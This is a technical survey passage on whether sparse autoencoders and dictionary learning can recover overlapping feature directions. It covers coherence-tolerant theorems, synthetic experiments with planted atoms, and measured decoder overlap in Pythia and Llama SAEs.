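| Sparse codes are unique | Stands for every k | Fails from k = 2 |
| Coherence bound | Covers only k = 1 | Covers only k = 1, which is the true limit |
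| OMP and basis pursuit, no noise | Stand for every k | Fail when both children are active with equal weights |
| Lasso finds the support | Stands, but with a margin of 0.036 at k = 3 | Fails for two children with positive weights, whatever the penalty |
| Restricted isometry | Fails from k = 3, because similar atoms add up (δ₃ = 1.8) | Fails at k = 3, because the atoms are dependent (δ₃ = 1) |
| Squared error with known support | Up to 10 times the squared noise | Up to 3.4 times for two active atoms, unlimited for three |
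| Noiseless data determine the dictionary | Stands, given enough varied supports | Does not apply from k = 2 |

The theorems for random supports require a coherence of order 1/log N, so they cover neither example. Their conclusions can still hold when the overlap comes from one shared direction.

The outcome of learning a dictionary by L1 minimization depends heavily on the signs of the weights. For 768 atoms at pairwise cosine 0.9 in 768 dimensions, Wu and Yu's limit with random signs was k = 1. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in $\ell_1$-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) extends the analysis to nonnegative weights, and its condition holds for the same atoms for every k up to 729.

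They also prove that the true dictionary is the only sharp local minimum, meaning the only one around which the objective rises at least in proportion to the distance. It need not be the global minimum, and in one of their examples, with two perpendicular atoms, another dictionary has a lower objective. The slope they can guarantee is proportional to 1/‖D‖². For the dictionary with 768 equally similar atoms, ‖D‖² is 691, compared with 1 for perpendicular atoms, so the minimum may be very shallow in some directions. The theorem assumes noiseless data and linearly independent atoms, so it does not cover overcomplete dictionaries.

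Among the procedures with proofs of convergence, only the methods for square dictionaries and noiseless data still recover an equal-cosine cluster exactly.

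## Conditions that tolerate overlapping directions

Several guarantees replace low coherence with conditions that let atoms lie close together, but they cover recovery of less than the full code, restrict the weights, or make assumptions about which atoms are active together.

### Finding the group before the atom

Suppose that the atoms fall into known groups of m, and that each data point uses atoms from only q groups. Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, replace coherence with two numbers. The sub-coherence ν is the largest absolute cosine between two atoms in the same group. The block coherence measures overlap between groups:

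μ_B = (1/m) max ‖D_gᵀD_h‖ over all pairs of different groups g and h,

where D_g contains the atoms of group g and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. They also adapt OMP to select a whole group at each step, and L1 minimization to add up the lengths of the groups' weight vectors instead of individual weights. Both methods find the code if

(2q − 1)mμ_B + (m − 1)ν < 1.

For m = 1 this is the classical coherence bound. The condition hardly tolerates overlap inside a group, since ten atoms at cosine 0.9 make the second term 8.1. But when the groups are known, replacing each group's atoms with an orthonormal basis of their span makes ν zero and leaves the same groups active. The quantity mμ_B then becomes the largest canonical correlation between two groups, and the condition requires only that it be below 1/(2q − 1), however close the atoms inside a group are.

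This identifies the active groups, but finding the active members also requires the atoms within each group to be linearly independent, so that least squares can determine their weights. Ten atoms with pairwise cosine 0.9 are linearly independent, although least squares can still magnify the squared length of the noise up to tenfold. A group of two perpendicular children and the parent halfway between them is linearly dependent, so one can find the group but not always the active member.

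The gain over ordinary coherence can be large. Eldar and colleagues construct a family of dictionaries for which, with 2,000 atoms in 1,000 dimensions and groups of ten, recovery is guaranteed for five active groups, or 50 atoms, while ordinary coherence guarantees it for only five atoms. They caution that dividing random atoms into groups generally does not give good guarantees. For 1,638 randomly placed clusters of ten in 768 dimensions, the largest canonical correlation between two clusters is roughly 1/3, so the guarantee covers one active cluster and at best two. Without noise, codes would stay unique for up to 38 active clusters.

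### Recovering the signal but not the code

If two atoms are identical, the data point is the same whichever one is active. *Compressed Sensing with Coherent and Redundant Dictionaries* (Candès, Eldar and colleagues, 2010) therefore aims to recover the signal f = Dz rather than z. The measurements are y = Af + e, where e is noise and the known matrix A has fewer rows than f has coordinates. Among all signals consistent with y to within a noise level ε, the method chooses the one whose inner products with the atoms have the smallest sum of absolute values.

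The condition applies to A. It must nearly preserve the length of every signal that combines 2s atoms, with a constant δ₂ₛ below 0.08. Only the lengths of signals matter, so D may contain close or even identical atoms. A random A satisfies the condition with on the order of s log(N/s) rows. If D is a tight frame, scaled so that DDᵀ = I, the error is at most

C₀ε + C₁T/√s,

where T is the sum of the absolute inner products ⟨aⱼ, f⟩ after leaving out the s largest.

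In a simulation, Candès and colleagues recovered a signal of six radar pulses, 8,192 samples long, from 400 random measurements. Their dictionary had about 490,000 highly correlated atoms. The reconstruction was accurate even though the signal's code could not be recovered.

But the guarantee requires f to have large inner products with only a few atoms. A cluster perpendicular to all other atoms causes little trouble, because one active atom produces only ten large inner products. The random dictionary in SynthSAEBench does much worse. With 34 active atoms of weight 1, thousands of small inner products add up, and for s = 34 the term T/√s is about 17 times the length of the signal. The guarantee thus favours tight, separate clusters over nearly orthogonal random atoms. It may also be a poor guide to what the method can do, since *$\ell^1$-Analysis Minimization and Generalized (Co-)Sparsity*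 (2017) finds that this kind of analysis falls far short of explaining the method's success with highly redundant, coherent dictionaries.

The result is of limited use for language models because researchers want to recover the sparse code, not the signal. They can already read every coordinate of an activation vector, so recovering the signal only removes noise.

### Nonnegative weights

Most SAEs allow only nonnegative weights, which can make a code unique when signed codes are not. For example, four atoms can be arranged around a common direction like the corners of a square, with neighbours at cosine 0.9 and opposite corners at 0.8. Then a₁ + a₃ = a₂ + a₄, so with signed weights, two different pairs of neighbours can produce the same point, a₁ − a₂ = a₄ − a₃. But a₁ + a₂ has no other nonnegative code, regardless of how many atoms are used.

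To see why, take a vector v that is perpendicular to a₁ and a₂ and has a positive inner product with the other two atoms. If w is any nonnegative code for x = a₁ + a₂, then

0 = ⟨v, x⟩ = Σ wⱼ⟨v, aⱼ⟩.

No term on the right is negative, so w cannot use a₃ or a₄. The argument works at any coherence if such a v exists and the active atoms are linearly independent. No such v exists for the opposite corners a₁ and a₃, and their sum has a second code.

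Bruckstein, Elad and Zibulevsky proved a general uniqueness theorem for nonnegative codes in 2008. They assume that some vector h has a positive inner product with every atom. Every code w of x satisfies Σ wⱼ⟨h, aⱼ⟩ = ⟨h, x⟩, so all nonnegative codes of x have the same weighted sum of absolute values, Σ |wⱼ|⟨h, aⱼ⟩. If one of them is sparse enough to be the unique minimizer of this sum among all codes of x, it is the only nonnegative code of x. How sparse it must be still depends on coherence, but multiplying the data and dictionary by a suitable invertible matrix first can reduce the overlap between atoms.

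Atoms on a curve show how much overlap nonnegative codes can tolerate. Let the atoms be

a(t) = (1, cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t)/√3

at 100 evenly spaced angles t. Neighbouring atoms have a cosine of 0.997, yet every code with one or two positive weights is the only nonnegative code for its point. For active atoms at angles t₁ and t₂, the required v comes from the function (1 − cos(t − t₁))(1 − cos(t − t₂)), which is zero at those two angles and positive everywhere else. Such codes are extremely sensitive to noise, however. Each atom differs from the average of its two neighbours by only 0.5% of its length.

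Nonnegativity does not help when a parent p lies halfway between two children a and b, because a + b = √2 p uses only positive weights. The 2008 theorem also excludes opposite atoms, since h cannot have a positive inner product with both. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* cites evidence that trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite pairs. These pairs have a coherence close to 1, but exactly opposite atoms are harmless when codes are nonnegative, because a sparse nonnegative code over opposite pairs is equivalent to a signed code over half as many atoms.

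### Overlap in the supports that occur

An SAE only has to handle the combinations of atoms that occur in its data. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* uses this to weaken the restricted isometry condition. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if any two training runs on unlimited data must give almost the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. The definition doesn't compare the learned atoms with a true dictionary, so an SAE that merges the same two true atoms in every run can still count as nearly identifiable.

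The paper first proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Its example starts with k perpendicular atoms e₁, …, e_k, where k is at least 2, and adds

(e_{k−1} + κe_k)/√(1 + κ²) and (κe_{k−1} + e_k)/√(1 + κ²)

for some κ between 0 and 1. Any remaining atoms lie in the same k-dimensional space. The two new atoms span the same plane as e_{k−1} and e_k, so either pair can represent any point in that plane. For any continuous encoder with at most k active atoms, there is then another that reconstructs every input equally well but uses different supports on some inputs, as long as some reconstruction has a component in that plane. The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist, and this one is extreme, because all its atoms fit into k dimensions.

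To rule out such cases, the paper introduces the approximate restricted isometry property. Let S be the union of the supports of two independently drawn data points. The property holds at level δ if, for almost every S, all eigenvalues of the Gram block D_SᵀD_S lie within δ of 1. Ordinary restricted isometry requires this for every set of 2k atoms. The definition must use unions because uniqueness depends on comparing the codes of different points.

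The theorem also makes two main assumptions about the codes:

- **Richness.** For every atom i, two supports that share only atom i occur with positive probability. For every pair of atoms, two disjoint supports, each containing one of the pair, also do.
- **Diversity.** For each support that occurs, the weights vary in all k dimensions. More precisely, their probability density stays above a positive constant on some region of positive volume.

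Formalizing the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, with the help of GPT-6 Astra revealed that an earlier version of the diversity assumption was too weak. The proof needs k varied codes that share a support in both SAEs, not just in the first. Lean has checked the argument from that point on. The formalization also showed that the second half of the richness assumption is unnecessary.

Suppose that both SAEs have the same number of atoms and the same k, satisfy these conditions, and reconstruct every input to within ε. Let B be the greatest length of an input, and let ζ be the smallest singular value of the matrix formed by the k varied codes. Define

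α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²) and r = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)).

If r is at most √(1 − δ)/4, then after matching order and signs, each atom lies within 2r of its counterpart, and the codes of any input differ by at most

2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k r(B + ε)/(1 − δ).

Both bounds go to zero with ε. The proof follows the 2006 uniqueness argument, but the subspaces of the two SAEs match only approximately.

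The theorem permits much less reconstruction error when directions overlap more. With ζ fixed, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.9 cuts the permitted error by a factor of about 21. The proof's general formula for ζ is also extremely pessimistic. For 4,096 atoms and k = 40, it gives a value less than 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ times the proof's bound on the length of a code. Even with the best possible ζ and δ, typical errors in the paper's own language-model SAEs are about 60 times too large for the theorem to apply.

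### Estimating the condition on a trained model

The paper does not compute δ directly. For a set S, it measures the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1,

R(S) = tr((D_SᵀD_S)²)/|S| − 1.

R(S) is the sum of the squared cosines between an atom in S and the other atoms in S, averaged over all atoms in S. If z is a standard Gaussian vector, ‖D_SᵀD_S z‖²/|S| is an unbiased estimate of R(S) + 1. This estimate takes little enough computation to use as a penalty during training.

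Checking all pairs of inputs would take too much computation, so the paper takes one input and lets S be the 2k atoms with the largest absolute encoder scores before the cutoff is applied. Because the encoder is nearly linear, the k atoms in S that are not active tend to point in similar directions to the active ones, so they are likely to cause the most trouble when paired with them.

Like the penalty of Miller and colleagues, however, this average changes little when one atom is replaced with a copy of another. For 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the replacement raises R(S) only from about 0.10 to 0.13, but it raises δ to at least 1. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of an 80 × 80 matrix are also easy to compute, so one could estimate δ itself on sampled pairs of inputs, although no sample can show that the property holds for almost every pair.

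### Siblings and children

The approximate property tolerates less overlap than its definition may suggest. Two atoms that are never active together still appear in the same union whenever one data point uses the first and another uses the second, so δ is at least the mutual coherence of all the atoms in use. The property is more tolerant than ordinary restricted isometry for larger groups of atoms, because it constrains a group only if two supports together can contain it.

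The table tests four patterns, ignoring interference from unrelated atoms.

| Pattern | Approximate restricted isometry | Richness |
|---|---|---|
| Siblings at cosine 0.9 that are never active together | Holds, with δ = 0.9 | Can hold |
| Three siblings at cosine 0.9, any two of which can be active together | Fails, with δ = 1.8 | Can hold |
| One child at cosine 0.9 to its parent, never active without it | Holds, with δ = 0.9 | Fails |
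| Two exclusive children and a parent halfway between them | Fails, with δ = 1 | Holds only if each child is sometimes active without the parent |

Overlapping directions are easier to tolerate when siblings are mutually exclusive, which is plausible for some concepts. Bhalla and colleagues describe SAE atoms that each cover a small part of a curve, such as a range of temperatures, and are rarely active together. But they also find that SAEs often use many redundant atoms at once, in which case the atoms would not be mutually exclusive.

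Even exclusive siblings can violate the property when k is large. With 34 active atoms per point in 768 dimensions, and a union that contains two siblings at cosine 0.9, interference from unrelated atoms raises the union's largest eigenvalue to about 2.09, so δ exceeds 1. By the same estimate, the property can hold only up to about k = 18.

This failure, like that of the three siblings, comes from the upper limit on the eigenvalues. The proof uses that limit in only one step, where any finite limit would work. With separate constants for the smallest and largest eigenvalues, the theorem should also cover siblings that are active together. For ten siblings at cosine 0.9, α would fall from 0.32 to about 0.15.

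A child that is never active without its parent is a more fundamental problem. Any two supports that contain the child also contain the parent, so no two supports have only the child in common. This applies to 10,752 of the 16,384 atoms in SynthSAEBench. The data do not determine the direction of such a child, as Peng and colleagues showed with an example of a parent and child, so two training runs could learn different directions for it.

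The richness assumption can hold if the child sometimes appears alone, however rarely. These cases count because the theorem assumes that the error is small on every input, not just on average.

### Reading out nearly parallel atoms

A linear readout estimates each weight by a single inner product, ⟨bᵢ, x⟩, where the probe bᵢ need not point in the same direction as the atom aᵢ. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove that on the order of k² log N dimensions are enough for a linear readout to recover every k-sparse code with weights between −1 and 1 to within a fixed error, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(N/k) are necessary. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function does not improve this scaling.

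The upper bound uses nearly orthogonal random atoms as their own probes. Each active atom then adds interference of at most μ, so μ must be of order 1/k. The lower bound holds for any atoms and probes, because the matrix of inner products ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ has rank at most d, and a matrix with ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank.

Only the overlap between one atom and another atom's probe matters, so the atoms themselves can be almost parallel. Garg and colleagues construct an example from nearly perpendicular unit vectors cᵢ, a* and b*:

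aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*.

The shared parts a* and b* are nearly perpendicular, so they contribute almost nothing to ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩. With λ = 3, any two atoms have cosine 0.9, and so do any two probes, but each atom has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe.

Longer probes amplify noise. Here every atom and every probe has length √10, so rescaling the atoms to length one gives probes of length 10. Noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate then changes each estimated weight by about 10σ, compared with σ for perpendicular atoms. At cosine 0.99, the change is about 100σ.

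Much of this extra length comes from making the probes nearly parallel too. Using cᵢ alone as the probe reads out the same atoms with a length of √10, or about 3.2, after rescaling. A second result of Garg and colleagues shows that some extra length is unavoidable. If the readout is nearly exact and every atom and probe has length close to 1, all pairs of atoms must be nearly perpendicular. For a pair at cosine 0.9, an atom's length times its probe's length must be at least about 2.3.

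The construction relies on one direction shared by all the atoms. With many separate clusters, the longer probes that distinguish siblings also amplify interference from unrelated atoms. In 768 dimensions with 34 active atoms of weight 1, distinguishing siblings at cosine 0.9 raises the standard deviation of that interference from about 0.21 to 0.66. Returning it to 0.21 would require reducing the number of active atoms to about a tenth.

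## Experiments with deliberately overlapping dictionaries

Researchers have trained SAEs on data with planted overlapping atoms to test whether an ordinary SAE will find them, which a guarantee that tolerates overlap does not settle. Clusters of atoms caused a moderate loss. A direction shared by every atom left almost all of a TopK autoencoder's units inactive. But TopK also failed in one experiment with random, nearly perpendicular atoms once there were enough of them, so overlap is only one of several possible causes of failure.

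### Random atoms and clusters

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* generates data from 4,096 known atoms in 768 dimensions. In one version the atoms are uniformly random directions, and in the other they are drawn from a mixture of Gaussians and scaled to length one, so they form clusters. Each data point is made by drawing a weight for every atom from a normal distribution and keeping the 40 largest in absolute value, with no added noise. These weights have random signs and nearly equal sizes, with about nine in ten between 2.6 and 3.3 in absolute value. Atoms from the same cluster are active together only by chance. Apart from the clusters, this is the kind of data that most of the theorems assume.

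They train four designs, each on about 82 million points:

- TopK is the usual design, with 40 active atoms per point.
- AbsTopK keeps the 40 scores with the largest absolute values, so weights can be negative.
- iSAE adds to AbsTopK the penalty on R(S), the average overlap among atoms likely to be active together.
- iSAE-ME also replaces the single encoder pass with five, each correcting the scores with the code from the pass before.

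The researchers then compare runs that differ only in their random seed. In the table, atom agreement is the mean absolute cosine between matched atoms of two runs. Code agreement is the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. The last column repeats the code comparison using OMP instead of the trained encoder. Inputs have length one, so an error of 0.3 is 30% of the squared length.

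| Planted atoms | Design | Squared error | Atom agreement | Code agreement | Code agreement with OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Random | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Random | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Random | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Clustered | TopK | 0.357 | 0.633 | 0.149 | 0.250 |
| Clustered | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.804 | 0.393 | 0.675 |
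| Clustered | iSAE | 0.319 | 0.843 | 0.497 | 0.706 |
| Clustered | iSAE-ME | 0.040 | 0.932 | 0.873 | 0.877 |

TopK's low scores probably have little to do with overlap. Half of the planted weights are negative, but TopK's weights cannot be negative, so it needs two units per atom, one pointing each way. Its 4,096 units therefore have 8,192 directions to cover. If each run learned a random half of these directions perfectly, the best matching between two runs would pair 62.5% of the units exactly and the rest with unrelated units. The average cosine would be about 0.66, not far above the 0.61 measured for random atoms.

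AbsTopK does not have this problem, and its results on random atoms show how much the encoder hurts performance. Two runs learn nearly the same atoms but share only about 26 of the 40 active atoms on a typical point. Encoding with OMP instead raises that to about 38 without changing the learned atoms. Training with the five-pass encoder also improves the atoms and nearly eliminates the error. Both runs have then almost certainly found the planted dictionary, because hardly any other could reproduce the data so accurately with 40 atoms per point.

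The two iSAE-ME rows give the clearest estimate of the effect of clustering itself. Atom agreement falls from 0.999 to 0.932 and code agreement from 0.997 to 0.873. OMP hardly improves on the clustered result, so a weak encoder does not explain the remaining disagreement. With AbsTopK, clustering lowers atom agreement about twice as much, from 0.935 to 0.804, but the reconstruction error also falls slightly, so judging by error alone would make the clustered task seem easier.

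Atom agreement may also understate the damage. If one run learns an atom and the other learns only its neighbour at cosine 0.9, the matched pair still scores 0.9, whereas two random atoms would score close to zero. Code agreement is harder to inflate this way.

The effect of the overlap penalty is ambiguous. On clustered data, it lowers R(S) from 0.229 to 0.095 and raises atom agreement between runs from 0.804 to 0.843. But random atoms have an R(S) of about 0.10, so with the penalty, the learned atoms that compete on a given point are spread out as if there were no clusters. iSAE-ME reconstructs the same data far better with an R(S) of 0.230. The penalty may therefore have made two runs agree more closely by moving both away from the planted atoms. The researchers report only comparisons between runs, although comparing the learned atoms with the planted ones would have shown whether this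 happened.

The clusters also appear to be mild. The description of the experiment doesn't give their number or tightness, but R(S) allows a rough estimate. Clustering raises R(S), the average sum of squared cosines, by about 0.13. The increase would be the same if every atom had one extra neighbour at cosine 0.36, or if about one atom in six had one at cosine 0.9.

### The same designs on a language model

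The researchers also trained the four designs on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with the same dimension, number of atoms and sparsity as before. The designs ranked in a different order this time.

| Design | Squared error | Atom agreement | Code agreement | Code agreement with OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
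| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The five-pass encoder was nearly perfect on random atoms, but here it has the lowest agreement between runs despite having the lowest error. OMP helped on the planted data whenever the encoder was weak, but here its codes agree less between runs than the encoder's. The overlap penalty makes OMP's codes more consistent but the encoder's less so. On the image model DINOv2, the five-pass encoder and OMP also have low agreement, but the penalty raises the encoder's code agreement from 0.524 to 0.585.

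*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* attributes the five-pass encoder's poor performance mainly to optimization. Another possible cause is that the activations are not exactly sparse. With about 15% of the squared length unexplained, many different supports can fit a point almost equally well, and a more flexible encoder can select from more of them.

Allowing negative weights, as AbsTopK does, cut TopK's error by 29% on random planted atoms but slightly increased it on Pythia. If half of a language model's weights were negative, as in the planted codes, AbsTopK should have had a clear advantage on Pythia too. The planted codes are therefore probably unrealistic in this respect, and TopK's poor results on them are weak evidence of how it handles language models.

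### One direction shared by every atom

Chaudhry and colleagues build dictionaries with much stronger overlap. They use 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions and mix the same fixed direction into each atom, so that any two atoms have a cosine of about ρ. Each noiseless data point has 16 active atoms, chosen uniformly at random, with weights between 1 and 3. They build dictionaries for five values of ρ but discuss only the lowest and highest.

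At ρ = 0, all the designs tested work reasonably well and explain similar amounts of variance, although TopK has some dead units, which never activate. At ρ = 0.9, a TopK autoencoder with 16 active units per point explains 47.0% of the variance, and 97.7% of its 1,024 units are dead, which leaves about 24 working. With 32 active units per point, it explains 54.7% of the variance, and 96.5% of the units are dead, which leaves about 36.

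Their own design, the adaptive elastic net SAE, does better. It penalizes squared weights as well as absolute ones, and adjusts the absolute penalty for each unit according to that unit's average activity. It explains 50.7% of the variance with roughly 16 active units and 66.5% with roughly 32. About 41% of its units are dead in both cases.

Chaudhry and colleagues report dead units, explained variance, how well conditioned the learned atoms are and how much they overlap, but none of these scores measures recovery, because the learned atoms are not matched to the planted ones. The explained variance still gives some indication of what TopK learned. At ρ = 0.9, the shared direction carries about 41% of the variance, because the total weight differs from point to point. Projecting the data onto that direction and 23 others would explain between 47% and 52%, depending on which others are chosen.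 TopK, with its 24 live units, explains no more than that, so it has probably learned a coarse summary of the data instead of individual atoms.

The elastic net design has probably not found the planted atoms either. With the planted atoms and their codes, 16 active units would explain all the variance, but the design explains only half. The learned atoms also seem to overlap much less than the planted ones. The condition number of the active atoms' Gram matrix (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue) is about 21 for the learned atoms and about 260 for 16 planted atoms. A live unit also does not necessarily represent a distinct atom, because a penalty on squared weights favours spreading weight over several similar units.

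It is also unclear why the per-unit penalty helps. Chaudhry and colleagues say it helps by restraining the most active units, but their formula penalizes those units less.

The geometry alone accounts for little of this failure. By the normal approximation used for SynthSAEBench, a Lasso given the planted atoms would find the full support of roughly 94% of points once the shared direction is projected out.

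A more likely cause is that the shared direction also gives the data a large mean. All the weights are positive, so their contributions along that direction add up. At ρ = 0, the mean has length 1, and points typically lie about 8 away from it. At ρ = 0.9, the mean has length 30, and points typically lie only 3.4 away. The encoder receives the data without subtracting an offset, and the decoder's offset starts at zero. With random initial directions, the scores at ρ = 0.9 therefore vary about nine times as much across units as they do across points for a single unit. Nearly the same units win on every point, and only winning units receive a training signal.

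The TopK autoencoders in this experiment also lacked the auxiliary loss commonly used to revive dead units. Chaudhry and colleagues left it out to see which designs avoid dead units without help. The training recipe in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* includes such a loss and starts the offset at the data's geometric median, which would remove most of the mean. Either change might prevent much of the collapse at ρ = 0.9. So the 97.7% figure describes this training setup on data with a large mean, and may not apply to other dictionaries with cosines of 0.9.

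### More atoms without more overlap

*Beyond SAEs* (October 2026) instead uses random atoms, planting 3,072 to 12,288 of them in 768 dimensions. About 60 are active per point, with positive weights that average about 1. Each SAE has as many units as there are planted atoms, so it has room for all of them. The paper measures recovery directly, as the mean cosine between learned and planted atoms after one-to-one matching.

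Adding atoms to such a dictionary raises its coherence only slightly, from about 0.19 at 3,072 atoms to about 0.21 at 12,288. The table shows recovery when all atoms are equally common.

| Planted atoms | Samples containing each atom | TopK | ReLU with L1 penalty | Matching pursuit SAE | Sparse coding per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 19,500 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6,144 | 9,800 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
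| 9,216 | 6,500 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 12,288 | 4,900 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Random directions would score about 0.14 at the largest size, so TopK has learned almost nothing about the atoms there. Its codes also have an average correlation of only 0.02 with the planted ones.

The last column shows ConSDL, the researchers' own method, which has no encoder. For each sample, it runs an iterative L1 solver on the current dictionary and then refits the selected weights without the penalty. It updates the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error and penalizes very similar atoms that are active together. At 12,288 atoms, its codes have a correlation of 0.94 with the planted ones. On Pythia activations with a dictionary of that size, it takes about ten times as long to train as TopK.

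The limits of a single encoder pass do not fully explain TopK's collapse. If someone knew the atoms and kept the 60 highest scores, about 45 of the 60 would be right at 3,072 atoms and about 39 at 12,288, by the same normal approximation as before. That decline is gradual, while TopK's recovery drops from nearly complete to nearly random.

Recomputing the codes also does not help when the learned dictionary is wrong. When the researchers kept TopK's learned atoms and recomputed the codes with an L1 solver, the correlation with the planted codes rose from 0.86 to 0.95 at 3,072 atoms but stayed at 0.02 at 12,288. At the larger size, the solver helps only if it is used during training.

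The matching pursuit SAE has an iterative encoder that takes 60 steps per sample, both during and after training, yet it still collapses between 6,144 and 9,216 atoms. ConSDL differs from it by choosing all weights jointly, refitting them and penalizing near-duplicates. The researchers tested the refitting and the penalty separately only on real activations, so the planted data do not show which difference matters.

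Training may have been too short for TopK. The researchers generated one million samples for every dictionary and went through them five times, whereas the SAEs in SynthSAEBench were trained on 200 million points. Because the number of samples was the same for every dictionary, each atom appears in a quarter as many samples at 12,288 atoms as at 3,072. ConSDL's success shows that the samples contain enough information, but not that TopK had enough training steps to use it.

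A second set of tests, in which atoms have unequal frequencies, provides some indirect evidence. The atom of rank r is active with probability proportional to r^(−β), so a higher β makes common atoms more common and rare ones rarer. TopK's recovery changes with β as follows.

| Planted atoms | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
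| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

For TopK, imbalance improves recovery in the two larger dictionaries, although *Beyond SAEs* describes recovery as getting worse with both size and imbalance. That description fits TopK only in the two smaller dictionaries. Frequent atoms stand out because they appear in many more samples, so the SAE can learn them first and then subtract them. When all atoms are equally frequent, none stands out, and training may never get started. More training might help in that case, but the researchers did not test this. ConSDL scores 0.92 or higher in all 16 settings.

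These tests also show how far agreement between runs can be trusted when the true atoms are unknown. Across all methods and settings, agreement correlates at 0.90 with recovery of the planted atoms. But there are large exceptions, such as the matching pursuit SAE with 3,072 atoms and β = 0.7, where two runs have an atom agreement of 0.60 but a recovery of only 0.25. The two runs share directions that are not in the planted dictionary. The clustered experiment in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* relies entirely on agreement between runs, so its results could contain undetected errors of this kind.

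### Separating the causes

The table lists the comparison that comes closest to isolating each possible cause of failure.

| Possible cause | Closest comparison | What it leaves mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Random against clustered atoms, with the five-pass encoder | Errors that two runs share |
| Encoder, after training | OMP or an L1 solver on atoms already learned | Very little |
| Encoder, during training | One pass against five, on random atoms | Errors that two runs share, though the near-zero error makes them unlikely |
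| Number of atoms | 3,072 to 12,288 random atoms | Fewer samples of each atom |
| Atom frequencies | β from 0 to 1 at a fixed number of atoms | Fewer samples of rare atoms, and six atoms that are always active at β = 1 |
| Training budget | None | |

The table omits the test at ρ = 0.9 because that test changes both the overlap and the mean of the data. Subtracting the mean before training, or giving the weights random signs, would separate the two effects.

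None of these experiments includes a published score on clustered atoms for the method that performs best on random ones. ConSDL's penalty on similar atoms is harmless when the planted atoms are nearly perpendicular. If the true atoms had cosines of 0.9 and were sometimes active together, the same penalty would push the learned atoms away from the true ones, and the method could give consistent but wrong results.

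None of the three experiments reports recovery as clusters gradually tighten, for example from cosine 0.3 to 0.9 with everything else fixed. They also don't make atoms from the same cluster active together more or less often than chance, although the theory suggests that this matters a great deal. A test of overlapping hierarchies would give each child part of its parent's direction, which SynthSAEBench does not do. It would also vary how often siblings occur together, and score both the atoms and when they are active.

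## How much feature directions overlap in real models

Nobody can observe a language model's true feature directions, so researchers instead measure how much the atoms learned by an SAE overlap. These atoms overlap more than random directions do, and some decoders contain pairs that are almost identical or almost opposite. But the amount of overlap depends heavily on the SAE's training, so it is weak evidence about the coherence of the true features.

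### Closest neighbours

Chaudhry and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia 70M, with 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, and on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions. As in their synthetic tests, they left out the usual methods for reviving dead units. Their percentiles appear to describe each atom's absolute cosine with its closest neighbour, since the median over all pairs should be near 0.01 in 4,096 dimensions. The rows for random directions are estimates from the normal approximation.

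| Decoder | k | Dead atoms | Median | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | 16 | 2.3% | not reported | 0.33 | 0.986 |
| Pythia, TopK | 32 | 13.9% | not reported | 0.33 | 0.989 |
| Pythia, adaptive elastic net | 18 | 6.6% | not reported | 0.69 | 0.936 |
| Pythia, adaptive elastic net | 34 | 1.3% | not reported | 0.63 | 0.963 |
| Random directions, Pythia shape | | | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
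| Llama, TopK | 32 | 88.0% | 0.13 | 0.31 | 1.000 |
| Llama, TopK | 128 | 80.3% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 1.000 |
| Llama, adaptive elastic net | 34 | 55.4% | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.585 |
| Llama, adaptive elastic net | 126 | 39.3% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.989 |
| Random directions, Llama shape | | | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The high maximum depends on a single pair of atoms, and the Llama decoders have 8.6 billion pairs. Copying one atom of a random dictionary would raise the maximum from 0.10 to 1 and leave the percentiles unchanged. In the Pythia TopK decoders, only about 410 of the 4,096 atoms have a neighbour closer than 0.33, so most atoms are far from having a duplicate. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret the high maxima as nearly identical atoms. Because they take absolute values, a maximum near 1 could also come from two nearly opposite atoms, which are harmless when weights are nonnegative.

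The percentiles can understate how much live atoms overlap with their nearest neighbours, because they include dead atoms. A dead atom gets no training signal and stays roughly where it was when it stopped activating. In the Llama TopK decoder with k = 128, about 25,800 atoms are alive. The 10% of all atoms with the closest neighbours number about 13,100, so up to half of the live atoms could have an overlap of 0.44 or more with their nearest neighbour, even though the median over all atoms is 0.10.

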